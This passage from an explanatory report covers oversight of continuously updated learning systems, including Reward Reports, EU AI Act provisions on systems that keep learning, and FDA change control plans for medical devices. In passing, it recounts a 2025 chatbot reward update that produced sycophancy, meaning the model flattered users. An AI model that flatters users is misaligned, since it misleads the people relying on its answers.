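This kind of monitoring checks whether the system is working but can't confirm that the agent has learned the right thing. Trella and colleagues say that researchers can validate an online algorithm only after the trial ends. Oralytics therefore kept the code versions, random seeds and action probabilities needed to reconstruct the agent's decisions. A company would need similar records to find which of several hundred updates introduced a fault. A commercial product has no end date to prompt this validation, but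 Gazi and colleagues point out that people can analyse one batch of data while the agent learns from the next.

### Keeping a record of the reward

Gilbert and colleagues propose that designers use a document called a Reward Report to record why they chose a reward, which logs of data and code do not show. In it, designers state what the system should optimise, which alternatives they considered, what feedback they expect after release, and what evidence would prove their assumptions wrong. They revise the report as the system and its effects change. Model Cards, an established form of documentation, describe a particular model. A new card for each checkpoint could show how the model's test scores had changed, but not why the team had changed the reward.

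In an entry for Composer, Cursor might explain why it began to penalise broken tool calls, and state that a continued rise in such calls would mean the fix had not worked. OpenAI could have made an entry for the thumbs reward in April 2025. It did not announce that update proactively because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, and it later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. But a Reward Report would have helped only if someone had listed sycophancy as a risk and then tested for it.

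Companies show little sign of using Reward Reports. Neither Cursor nor OpenAI mentions keeping one in its account of what went wrong. Gilbert and colleagues showed that the format can fit very different systems by preparing examples for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, the game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control project. They also set up a public repository for contributions. Companies have a reason not to publish a report, since a precise description of the reward could help competitors copy it or users exploit it, but they could still keep one internally.

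### The EU AI Act

Two relevant provisions of the EU AI Act apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The first, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, covers systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs affect future inputs. Gilbert and colleagues mention predictive policing, where a system sends more patrols to areas with more recorded arrests. The patrols then record more arrests there, which seems to justify sending even more.

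The other provision, Article 43, covers updates. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before release, and a substantial modification normally requires a new one. Under the text adopted in 2024, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

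A system updated every five hours would have about 1,750 versions a year, too many to assess one by one. Its provider would have to define in advance what could change and how much performance could shift, then test whether every checkpoint stayed within those limits. A general promise to keep improving from user feedback would probably be too vague. Lyft's method would be harder to supervise this way because its values change every few seconds. There is no separate checkpoint to test, so the limits would have to be part of the algorithm.

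These duties do not apply yet. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes that an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 made to the Act. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as policing and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

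### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A manufacturer normally needs new permission to make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device.

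The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that such a plan have three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The FDA issued the current edition of its guidance in August 2025. It is not binding, but the permission to skip a new application comes from the law and covers only changes consistent with the authorised plan.

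The guidance explicitly includes automatic updates, which it calls continuous learning, so it does not rule out a five-hour cycle. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) notes that the plan must state whether updates will be automatic or manual, and explain how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model and evaluate its performance. Evaluation could be the hardest of these to do every five hours, since many medical outcomes take weeks to appear. A manufacturer could test each version on stored patient records, but these would not show how patients respond to the new version. When the FDA first finalised the guidance, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were still "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time.

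The law also fixes which version of a device later devices are compared with. Manufacturers often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes were made under the plan. A series of small updates therefore can't gradually lower the standard for later devices.

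### Which systems fall outside these rules

Health apps are the most likely to need a change plan. The FDA's definition of a device includes software intended to treat or prevent disease, but US law excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. An app sold to prevent dental disease might be covered, while a commercial version of HeartSteps, which prompts people to walk, might be exempt.

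Ride matching could be high-risk in Europe because the Act's list includes systems that allocate work based on individual behaviour or personal traits. A system that favoured drivers with a good record of accepting rides might qualify, while one that used only location and time might not. Listed systems with a minor role can be exempt, but under a rule reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people.

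Neither set of rules covers the ordinary use of Cursor's Tab and Composer, the news, video and social media feeds, or general-purpose chatbots, although the Act has separate duties for the models behind the chatbots. A company that updates one of these products every few hours does not need an authorised change plan under either law and can decide for itself whether to keep a held-out group.
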